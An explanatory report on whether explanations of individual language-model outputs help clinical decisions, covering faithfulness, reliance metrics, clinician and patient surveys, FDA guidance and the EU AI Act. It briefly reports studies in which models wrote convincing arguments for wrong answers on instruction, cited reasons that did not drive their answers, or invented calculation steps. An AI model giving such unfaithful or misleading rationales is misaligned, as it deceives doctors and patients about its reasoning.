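# Why users want explanations of individual language model outputs, and whether they help: evidence from clinical decision support

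## What a per-prediction explanation is and how its effect is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about an individual patient. Older examples include drug-interaction alerts and risk scores. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a doctor can now paste in a patient's notes and get back a suggested diagnosis in ordinary prose, with reasons. Those reasons are a per-prediction explanation, or local explanation, an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular case. Clinicians, patients and regulators often ask for such explanations. Experiments can test whether they improve decisions, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter measures and what the explained advice is compared with.

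### One suggestion, six explanations

Take an invented patient. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and a chest pain that sharpens when she breathes in. Surgeons replaced her knee twelve days ago. Her heart rate is 112, her oxygen saturation is 91%, and her chest X-ray is clear. A model processes the notes and suggests a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The suggestion could reach the doctor bare, or in any of these forms:

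| Form of explanation | What the doctor sees beside "pulmonary embolism" |
|---|---|
| Highlighted input features | The notes, with "knee replacement 12 days ago", "heart rate 112" and "saturation 91%" in colour |
| Written rationale | "Sudden pain on breathing and low oxygen soon after joint surgery suggest a clot. The clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely." |
| Ranked alternatives | Pulmonary embolism 70%, pneumonia 15%, heart attack 5%, other 10% |
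| Cited sources | A link to a guideline passage on recent surgery as a risk factor for clots |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier surgical patients with the same signs, two of whom had a clot on their scans |
| What would change the answer | "Without the recent surgery, and with a heart rate of 80, the first suggestion would have been pneumonia." |

Researchers call the highlighting "feature attribution" and the last form a "counterfactual explanation". A rationale is an explanation the model writes in ordinary language, and a chain of thought is a rationale written as reasoning steps that end in the answer. Two of the six are explanations only in a loose sense. A ranked list shows the alternatives but gives no reason for their order, and a guideline passage may support the suggested medicine without having influenced the model's output for this woman. Doctors can still use both to decide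 whether to accept the suggestion, so this report includes them.

A global explanation, by contrast, describes how a model works across all cases, such as which factors carry the most weight in its suggestions overall. Knowing that these are recent surgery and oxygen saturation may help a hospital choose a product, but a doctor still can't tell whether the surgery mattered for the patient in front of her. The two types can overlap. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a pooled analysis of experiments on explainable AI ("XAI"), classifies similar past cases as global explanations because examples illustrate a model's general behaviour. But a doctor who sees three such cases next to one patient will use them to interpret the suggestion for that patient.

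### What language models changed

Explaining a prediction used to require a procedure separate from the model that made it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used such a procedure to explain why a conventional classifier had labelled a hotel review as fake. It estimated how much each word had contributed to the label, and they coloured the words accordingly. Such highlighting can mislead, but it is at least computed from the classifier's behaviour.

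A language model can explain an answer without a second procedure. It generates the rationale as more text, the same way it produces the answer, and it can do this for any answer, including one supplied by someone else. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested whether such rationales make wrong answers more convincing. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they picked a "second-best" answer that was wrong but not absurd and told several models to argue for it. Online raters scored how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the argument, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's arguments raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, and the raters gave those arguments 4.68 for factual correctness. With Claude and GPT-3.5, the average rose by about a tenth of a point or less.

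The experiment does not measure how often a current model defends its own mistakes this well, because the models are several generations old, they were instructed to be convincing, and the wrong answers were close to correct. It does show that a fluent rationale is weak evidence for the answer it accompanies. In the emergency department, the same model could have written three fluent sentences in favour of pneumonia.

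### Correct, plausible and faithful

People who call an explanation "good" may mean several things. They may mean that the answer is correct (the woman does have a clot). They may mean that the explanation is correct, in that its reasons are true of the patient, medically sound, and support the conclusion. They may mean that it is plausible, or convincing to the person who reads it. Or they may mean that it is faithful, in that it reports what actually drove the model's answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness for language models, and argued that the demand for user-friendly systems pushes developers towards plausibility, which may make explanations less faithful.

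A model can give a correct and plausible reason that did not decide its answer, as an example in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) illustrates. GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, was given an exam question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. It correctly picked low parathyroid hormone, on the ground that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosomal deletion that can cause all of this. Among its key reasons it listed the malformed face, which is correct medicine and would satisfy most paediatricians. When Bolla and colleagues deleted the jaw and palate from the question, the answer stayed the same, but it changed when they deleted the heart defect instead. As far as this check can show, the malformed face did not decide the answer.

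A model that keeps its diagnosis after a clue is removed may still have used that clue. A doctor with two good clues would also keep the diagnosis after losing one of them, even if she had considered both. Bolla and colleagues describe the result as a measure of how sensitive the output is, not as proof of what happened inside the model.

A correct answer can come with a wrong explanation. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which examined language models on medical calculations, includes a case in which the final value was correct but the model had invented several intermediate steps. A wrong answer can also have a faithful explanation, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Suppose the breathless woman's notes mentioned an old panic disorder, and the model suggested a panic attack and gave the panic disorder as the reason. If that entry did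 drive the output, the rationale is faithful, and it is useful because it lets the doctor see at once what went wrong.

Unlike the other three, plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of an explanation whose technical vocabulary persuades a layperson, although a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. This matters for much of the experimental literature. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 had recruited novices.

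The four properties are related to some degree. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on both their diagnoses and their written reasoning, and the two scores were strongly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.85 over 3,033 pairs of case and model). The reasoning score measured agreement with an expert panel, which is a measure of correctness, not faithfulness. The correlation therefore can't rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the study concludes that it does. But it is good evidence that a correct diagnosis from these models usually comes with correct reasons.

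Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers asked other models to predict a given model's answers on new inputs, with and without its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. An incomplete explanation can therefore still carry information about the model. However, a developer cannot raise faithfulness by polishing the prose. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting brought models' explanations of what would change the answer closer to human judgement but made them less faithful.

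### Following advice when it is right

The usual goal is appropriate reliance, meaning that the doctor follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

To measure these, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant answer without help, then see the advice, then answer again. They argue that counting how often people end up agreeing with correct and with incorrect advice fails to distinguish a doctor who thought of an embolism herself and saw the model agree from one who thought of pneumonia and changed her mind. Only the second relied on the model. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, and build two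 ratios from the rest.

Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

**RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right**

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers the opposite disagreement:

**RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong**

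Both measures range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose doctors judge 200 patients as "embolism" or "no embolism". One group sees only the model's advice, and an equally skilled group sees the same advice with a rationale.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Finally right, advice alone | Finally right, advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 25 | 35 |
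| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 151 | 155 |

With the rationale, RAIR rises from 25/50 (50%) to 35/50 (70%), while RSR falls from 16/20 (80%) to 10/20 (50%). Accuracy still rises from 75.5% to 77.5% because the first kind of disagreement is more common than the second, so there are ten more correct decisions in the first group and only six more errors in the second. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement and miss that doctors who had been right now gave way to bad advice ten times instead of four.

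The more accurate the model, the fewer cases fall in the third row, and the further RSR can drop without a noticeable change in average accuracy. Accuracy also counts every error alike, though a missed embolism and an unnecessary scan have very different consequences for the patient. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about physicians, whose mean accuracy can rise while the more dangerous error gets worse. The pattern in the invented tables also appears in published results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher RAIR and lower RSR.

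The two ratios leave out the last row of the table, where doctor and model make the same mistake and a persuasive rationale may remove any remaining doubt. They can also be based on few observations. Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions, but the physician was initially right and the model wrong in only 48, so their estimate of RSR is much less certain than their estimate of accuracy. The method also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which a busy doctor may never do when the suggestion is already on her screen.

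One would expect low RSR from automation bias, a tendency first described in aviation to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission, such as starting a blood thinner because the model suggested it, without checking the scan, from errors of omission, such as never looking for a clot because no alert appeared. Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance, which is the wrong outcome in a given case. A doctor who weighs the evidence carefully and is still misled has over-relied without showing automation bias. Chanda and colleagues note that pure automation bias would appear as high RAIR with RSR near zero.

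Wrong suggestions can mislead clinicians even without an explanation. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

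### Four outcomes, and one comparison

Trust, reliance, accuracy and confidence calibration are distinct, but studies sometimes use one as a stand-in for another. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Doctors' reports that they trust a system more when it gives explanations are therefore only a rough guide to how they will act.

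Reliance and accuracy can also change by different amounts. In the invented table, agreement with the model rises from 159 cases to 175, or by eight percentage points, while accuracy rises by only two. Confidence calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, is a separate measure. A rationale that makes doctors more confident in both their right and wrong decisions could worsen calibration without changing any decision.

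*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance, accuracy and calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) separately. In the study, 320 online participants guessed people's incomes and students' exam results with the help of predictions from GPT-4o. They followed the predictions more often when a neutrally worded explanation was included than when they saw the predictions alone. The explanation did not make them more accurate, and their calibration did not detectably change. These were laypeople doing non-medical tasks, but the explanation would have appeared to help if the study had measured only reliance.

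The comparison group matters as much as the outcome, and the right comparison for an explanation is the same advice without it. In the invented example, the doctors were right in 65% of cases before they saw any advice, 75.5% after unexplained advice, and 77.5% after advice with a rationale. The rationale therefore contributed only two points of the 12.5-point gain. Schemmer and colleagues gave their control group only the verdict on each hotel review, and Haag pools comparisons with unaided people separately from comparisons with unexplained advice. Chanda and colleagues compared physicians' unaided answers with their answers after they had seen both the model's answer and its sources. That design measures the combined effect of the two, so it can't show how much of the gain was due to the sources.

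Even when a study uses the right control, its overall gain should be broken down by whether the advice was correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the same advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. In the analysis of incorrect advice alone, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference easily explained by chance.

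## What clinicians, patients and regulators ask explanations to do

An emergency doctor may want an explanation so that she can catch a mistake before she orders a scan. Her patient, the hospital's lawyer and the trainee working with her may want one for other purposes, and an explanation that suits one of them can be useless to another. Six reasons for wanting explanations recur in interviews, policy papers and law.

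| Reason | Who gives it | What the explanation has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Clinicians and hospitals | Make people willing to use the system, ideally only as far as its accuracy warrants |
| Checking | Clinicians and the US regulator | Let a professional compare the model's reasons with what she knows and spot errors |
| Responsibility | Physicians | Give the physician grounds that she could defend if the patient came to harm |
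| Talking with the patient | Clinicians and patients | Let the doctor tell the patient why she recommends something |
| Contesting a decision | Consumer organisations and EU lawmakers | Let the affected person find and challenge a mistake |
| Learning | Senior staff, on behalf of juniors | Teach something that the reader can use on the next patient |

### Why each group wants reasons

Researchers often treat trust as a condition for hospitals to adopt medical AI. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that patients must trust their physicians to interpret the output responsibly, physicians must trust the tool, and institutions must trust that it will not compromise ethical and professional standards. A single explanation is unlikely to satisfy all three, and the paper concludes that trust will depend partly on how well explanations fit the different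 needs of doctors and patients.

*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, found ten studies that discuss how a system gains trust by explaining its final decision. In one of them, doctors who tried a decision support tool for psychiatry felt comfortable with it, partly because it gave reasons for its choices. One physician was "never surprised" by its recommendations, but a tool that never surprises her has little chance to correct her. Two of the ten studies found that explanations matter even more when the AI disagrees with the clinician. The clinician then needs an explanation that helps her work out which of the two is wrong.

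*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with 14 clinicians from Australian critical care. Seven described explanations as prompting a safety check or making a heavy mental load easier to manage. Six said the need for explanation depends on how complex the patient and the decision are. A children's nurse said software that assigns beds needs little explanation compared with software that diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who might instead have chronic lung disease.

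Two senior doctors in the same interviews show why checking is hard. One, who works in newborn care, preferred one method of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". A doctor who prefers explanations that match her existing view will mostly get reassurance from them. The other would rethink a case if the explanation were plausible. A doctor who does this will rethink for wrong suggestions as well as right ones, unless the reasons for the wrong ones sound less plausible.

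*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) notes that physicians are, and feel, ethically, professionally and legally responsible for patient outcomes, and that they stand between patients and harmful AI outputs. Earlier research had found that legal worries influence medical decisions, but few researchers had asked how those worries should affect the design of explanations. If a doctor followed a suggestion that came without a rationale and missed the embolism, she could write in the notes only that the software had suggested something else. With a rationale, she could at least record which findings she had weighed.

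Better on-screen explanations would not supply legal, organisational or structural support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. In interviews with Dutch clinicians, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) found that people largely left trust and accountability to institutions, while clinicians reported that such support was limited.

A doctor needs to understand a recommendation before explaining it to a patient. Ankolekar (2026), writing in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the algorithm may only pass on its conclusion. The patient then hears the algorithm's conclusion repeated as if it were a second opinion. The patient may also not understand the explanation, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens, depending on the country, report difficulty accessing and understanding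 health information.

Patients and consumers can also use explanations to challenge decisions that go against them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decision without insight into why it was made. Its examples include credit, insurance, jobs and housing, but the argument also applies to a patient whom a system has placed at the back of a queue. Faithfulness matters a great deal here, because a patient given a plausible reason that did not drive the output will contest the wrong thing.

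Learning comes up less often as a reason for wanting explanations. Two of the Australian interviewees linked the need for explanations to experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff need them more than senior staff. But junior staff are also the least able to recognise a bad explanation. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers the most. A fluent rationale for a wrong answer could also lead a trainee to learn a mistaken rule, in addition to making the wrong diagnosis.

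Not all of these reasons depend on explanations improving accuracy. If explanations had no effect on diagnosis, the case for using them to check a model's output would be weaker, but a patient might still have a right to know why a hospital refused her something.

### What surveys and interviews found

Most of the older research concerns conventional machine learning, not language models. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, covered 16 articles on what health professionals want explained. Fourteen emphasized explaining an output after the model produces it, four discussed how the model works, and three discussed the data that went into it. The number of articles that mention a theme is a crude measure of how strongly anyone feels about it. Still, clinicians clearly want reasons for a particular result more than an account of how the model works.

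Mingels and Penders give more detail about the kind of reasons clinicians want. They reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. For the breathless woman, such a clinician would ask whether the suggestion justifies a scan now, and might have little interest in how much weight the model gave to her heart rate. The clinicians also experimented with the systems to learn for themselves when to rely on them. Sixteen interviews in one country are too few to show how common these views are, and they were conducted for a narrower study of information needs. But the mismatch is plausible, and it suggests that a technically better explanation could still fail to give clinicians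 what they are asking for.

In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), professionals who help patients reduce their cardiac risk used AI summaries of data the patients had collected. They based their trust on the summaries' accuracy and on knowing how the system had produced them. One participant trusted AI a great deal for descriptive statistics but probably wouldn't ask it about correlations. Participants who trusted the summary more were also more confident in their final physical activity plan. Several warned of "blind trust", which is a reasonable concern because people can become more confident in a plan without the plan being any better.

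The largest of these clinician studies comes from Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*. It is a vignette study, meaning that participants judged written cases and not patients in their care. Each of 275 Spanish health professionals rated 16 scenarios involving a clinical AI system. The scenarios varied eight features. Three concerned outcomes (the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis), and five concerned the process (a familiar interface, explainability, agreement within the team, supervision and personalisation). A regression then estimated how far each feature moved the ratings:

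| Feature of the scenario | Effect on trust (beta) |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement within the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

Explainability affected trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did. Ríos-Díaz concludes that clinicians judge AI partly as they would a colleague, by social as well as technical cues.

I would not read the ratio of six too literally, because a coefficient depends on how much the feature varied.

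If the stated accuracy varied only between, say, 85% and 95%, while explainability was either present or absent, accuracy would seem to have little effect even among clinicians who cared about it. Ríos-Díaz also attributes 80.3% of the total effect to the process features, but five of the eight features belong to that group, so they would have accounted for 62.5% if all eight had equal effects. The interface result is more informative, because a familiar screen affected trust more than anything else in the table even though it is no evidence that a suggestion is right. This kind of trust can't be following reliability closely, and a developer could raise it with an explanation that didn't help doctors find errors.

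Patients seem to want different explanations from those clinicians want. A science-news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence Preferences During Diagnosis* (2026), describes a clinical scenario study with physicians and "patient proxies", people who stood in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, such as how a clot after surgery lowers the oxygen in the blood. The proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the answer. That fits the purposes above fairly well, since a patient may care most about what could have gone differently. But people can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it, and people imagining an illness may have different priorities from people who have one.

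Other surveys suggest that patients want general information about an AI system and oversight by a responsible human, rather than explanations of individual outputs. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, and human oversight was the main feature that appealed to them. Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that patients value information about an AI device's performance, regulatory status, added value and oversight by the provider, with odds ratios of 1.47 to 1.73 for trust and intention to use. Information about data privacy had less influence. Performance and regulatory status are the same for every patient, so information about them does not explain an individual output.

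Surveys and interviews are the right way to find out what people want from explanations and what raises their trust, but they can't show whether explanations improve decisions, because nobody compares participants' final decisions with correct answers.

### The American test: a basis that a professional can review

In the United States, an explanation can help decide whether software counts as a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, exempts decision support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

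1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

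Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require clearance or approval before a company sells it. The law therefore regulates products more lightly if they include good enough explanations, but does not require explanations in every product.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. It is not binding, and developers may meet the review criterion in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they provide:

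- the purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

Most of this describes the software in general, and only the information about the individual patient comes close to explaining a single prediction. The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching her data to guideline criteria. It also warns against information overload and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

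The worked examples make it clearer which programs pass. One passing program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease based on practice guidelines, shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, and indicates whether any expected data were missing. A failing program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the labelling describes the purpose, users and outputs. It fails because the doctor can't tell which inputs the software uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or what "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

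The demand for influential variables is close to a demand for faithfulness, because both concern what drove the output. However, the FDA describes no test of whether the variables shown on the screen are the ones that influenced the output. It says some developers may need usability testing, which could show that doctors understand a display but not that the display is accurate.

This gap matters most for language models, because a model's rationale may leave out what decided the answer, whereas software that implements a guideline can display the rule it applied. The FDA mentions AI techniques only as one possible approach that a developer should summarise. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the agency did not address. It remains unclear whether a model's own rationale can count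 as "the basis" for its recommendation.

Two changes from the 2022 version affect explanations. The first is that the FDA now allows more software that gives a single recommendation. It still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, calls this a relaxation. The change also makes the explanation more important, because a doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of a ranked list has no alternatives to compare it with, only the reasons for it.

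The other change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. It now places urgency under the review criterion, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to examine the basis of an urgent recommendation. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, a reference to the old position remained in the January text, perhaps by oversight, and the correction of 29 January deleted a reference of this kind. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision is "time critical". But the new reasoning is more sensible than the old, because a professional who has no time to read an explanation cannot use it to review the recommendation.

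For the woman with the suspected embolism, a single heart rate, a single oxygen reading and a radiologist's report that her X-ray is clear generally count as medical information. If the software read the X-ray image itself, it would fail the first criterion. Even if it didn't read the image, a suggestion about a possible clot in an emergency department is probably time-critical, in which case the FDA would treat the software as a device however good its rationale was.

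The FDA bases this position on automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure because users can't adequately consider other information. Its remedy is to give users information and enough time to use it. The passage omits the possibility that an explanation might itself persuade a doctor to accept wrong advice. The criterion depends on what the software is intended to enable, and it does not require developers to measure how often doctors reject the software's errors.

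### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to explanations, but none requires every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning process to users. Many researchers believe that European law goes further. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a comparison of explanation methods for predicting the need for hospitalisation, states that the Act will require this.

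| Article | Who owes what to whom | Does it reach medical devices? | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer owes the hospital a system whose output it can interpret, with instructions | Yes, if they are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | The developer owes the people overseeing the system the means to interpret and override it | Yes, if they are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | The hospital owes an affected person an explanation of certain decisions | Only if their use also appears in Annex III | 2 August 2026, with a complication |

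Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed as sensitive in Annex III, or because it falls under a product law listed in Annex I, such as the EU's rules on medical devices. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if those rules require an outside body to assess the product, as they do for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

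In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for "deployers", such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The developer of a diagnostic tool therefore has to document any explanation function it has, but the article does not require every tool to have one.

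In the Commission's text, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it, all "as appropriate and proportionate". They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article gives available interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account. A hospital could meet many of these requirements with training, published error rates and an interface that makes suggestions easy to reject.

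*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. BEUC campaigned for this right and wants it to enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

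The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Annex III includes a few uses in or near health care, such as triaging emergency patients, determining eligibility for public health services, and pricing health insurance. Article 86 could therefore apply to a tool that placed the breathless woman low in the emergency queue, but not to one that suggested to her doctor that she was having a panic attack, unless that use was also listed. Where the right applied, the hospital would have to explain to her the decision and the AI's role in it, but it could do so without knowing which words in her notes had influenced the model's output.

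Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. A legal commentary from AlgoSoc describes it as overshadowed by an equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so it would usually not cover a diagnosis that a doctor reaches herself with some help from software.

The text of the Act therefore does not mandate an explanation of each output. It is more plausible that Article 13 would effectively require case-specific reasons for a tool whose output a hospital could not interpret without them. It is hard to predict how often assessors will decide that a tool needs such reasons, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems are late.

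That delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation from July, moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which includes medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

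The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how far a patient could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Medical devices might also become exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements before those requirements apply to them. The Omnibus removed only machinery from the relevant part of Annex I, so Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) treats AI-enabled devices as high-risk. But the law firm also points to a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, that proposal would keep medical devices within the Act but exempt them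 from its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later reinstated some of those requirements. If lawmakers adopt it before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to most diagnostic software.

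## When an explanation could improve a decision: the arguments

The FDA's review criterion and the EU's oversight rules are both based on the assumption that professionals can judge a suggestion better when they see the reasons for it. This is sometimes true, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when. Much of their work predates rationales written by language models, but most of it applies to those rationales with little change.

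### What a doctor learns from a rationale

A doctor knows that a model is right in 75% of cases like the one in front of her, and the model adds a rationale to its suggestion. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the effect this should have on her belief:

**odds that the advice is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of seeing this rationale if the advice is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the advice is wrong)**

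The rationale should raise her confidence only if it is more likely to accompany right advice than wrong advice. If the model's rationales are equally convincing for both, and she can judge only how convincing they are, the ratio of those two likelihoods is 1, and her odds should stay at 3 to 1 after reading. Feeling surer would be a mistake, though a natural one, as Ajwani and colleagues' raters showed when GPT-4 generated arguments for wrong answers.

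The rationale becomes informative once she can check it against the notes and her own knowledge. Say she finds a flaw in 60% of the rationales for wrong advice and in 10% of those for right advice. Over 1,000 cases, that gives:

| | Flaw found | No flaw found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Advice wrong | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Share of advice that is right | 33% | 87% | 75% |

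Her confidence that the advice is correct should rise from 75% to about 87% if she finds no flaw, and fall to 33% if she finds one. On a question with only two possible answers, she could follow the advice when she finds no flaw and choose the other answer when she does. She would then be right in 825 of 1,000 cases, compared with 750 if she always followed the model.

Checking the rationale is only useful if it can change what the doctor does. Even a one-in-three chance of a clot is far too high to send the breathless woman home, so her doctor would order the scan whether or not the rationale had a flaw.

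The figures of 60% and 10% depend on the reader as well as the model, and a trainee might find far fewer flaws. In the comparison of ten models on inpatient diagnoses, scores for diagnosis and reasoning were correlated. This suggests that an expert who can tell sound reasons from unsound ones learns something from a rationale.

### Why a gain in accuracy can mislead

Explanations can also raise average accuracy when nobody checks them. Let p be the model's accuracy. Where the advice is right, an explanation raises the share of correct final decisions by g, because more people follow it. Where the advice is wrong, it lowers that share by h, for the same reason. Right advice makes up a share p of all cases and wrong advice the rest, so:

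**net effect on accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × h**

Setting this to zero gives the accuracy above which explanations help on average:

**break-even accuracy = h ÷ (g + h)**

In the invented experiment with 200 patients, the model was right about 160 of them, so p is 80%. The rationale raised the number of correct decisions from 135 to 145 for those 160 patients, a gain of 6.25 percentage points, and lowered it from 16 to 10 for the other 40, a loss of 15 points. The net effect is 0.8 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 15, or two points, which matches the rise from 75.5% to 77.5%. The break-even accuracy is 15 ÷ (6.25 + 15), or about 71%, so the same rationales would have made the doctors less accurate if the model had been right only 65% of the time.

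Suppose an error caused by wrong advice does three times as much harm as an error that right advice prevents. Then h counts three times, the break-even accuracy rises to 88%, and the two-point gain becomes a loss. The formula assumes that g and h do not change with the model's accuracy, but they may, because people can lose trust in a model they have seen fail.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, though this could be due to chance. Together, these changes put the break-even accuracy at about 33%, which is lower than the accuracy of most models anyone would deploy.

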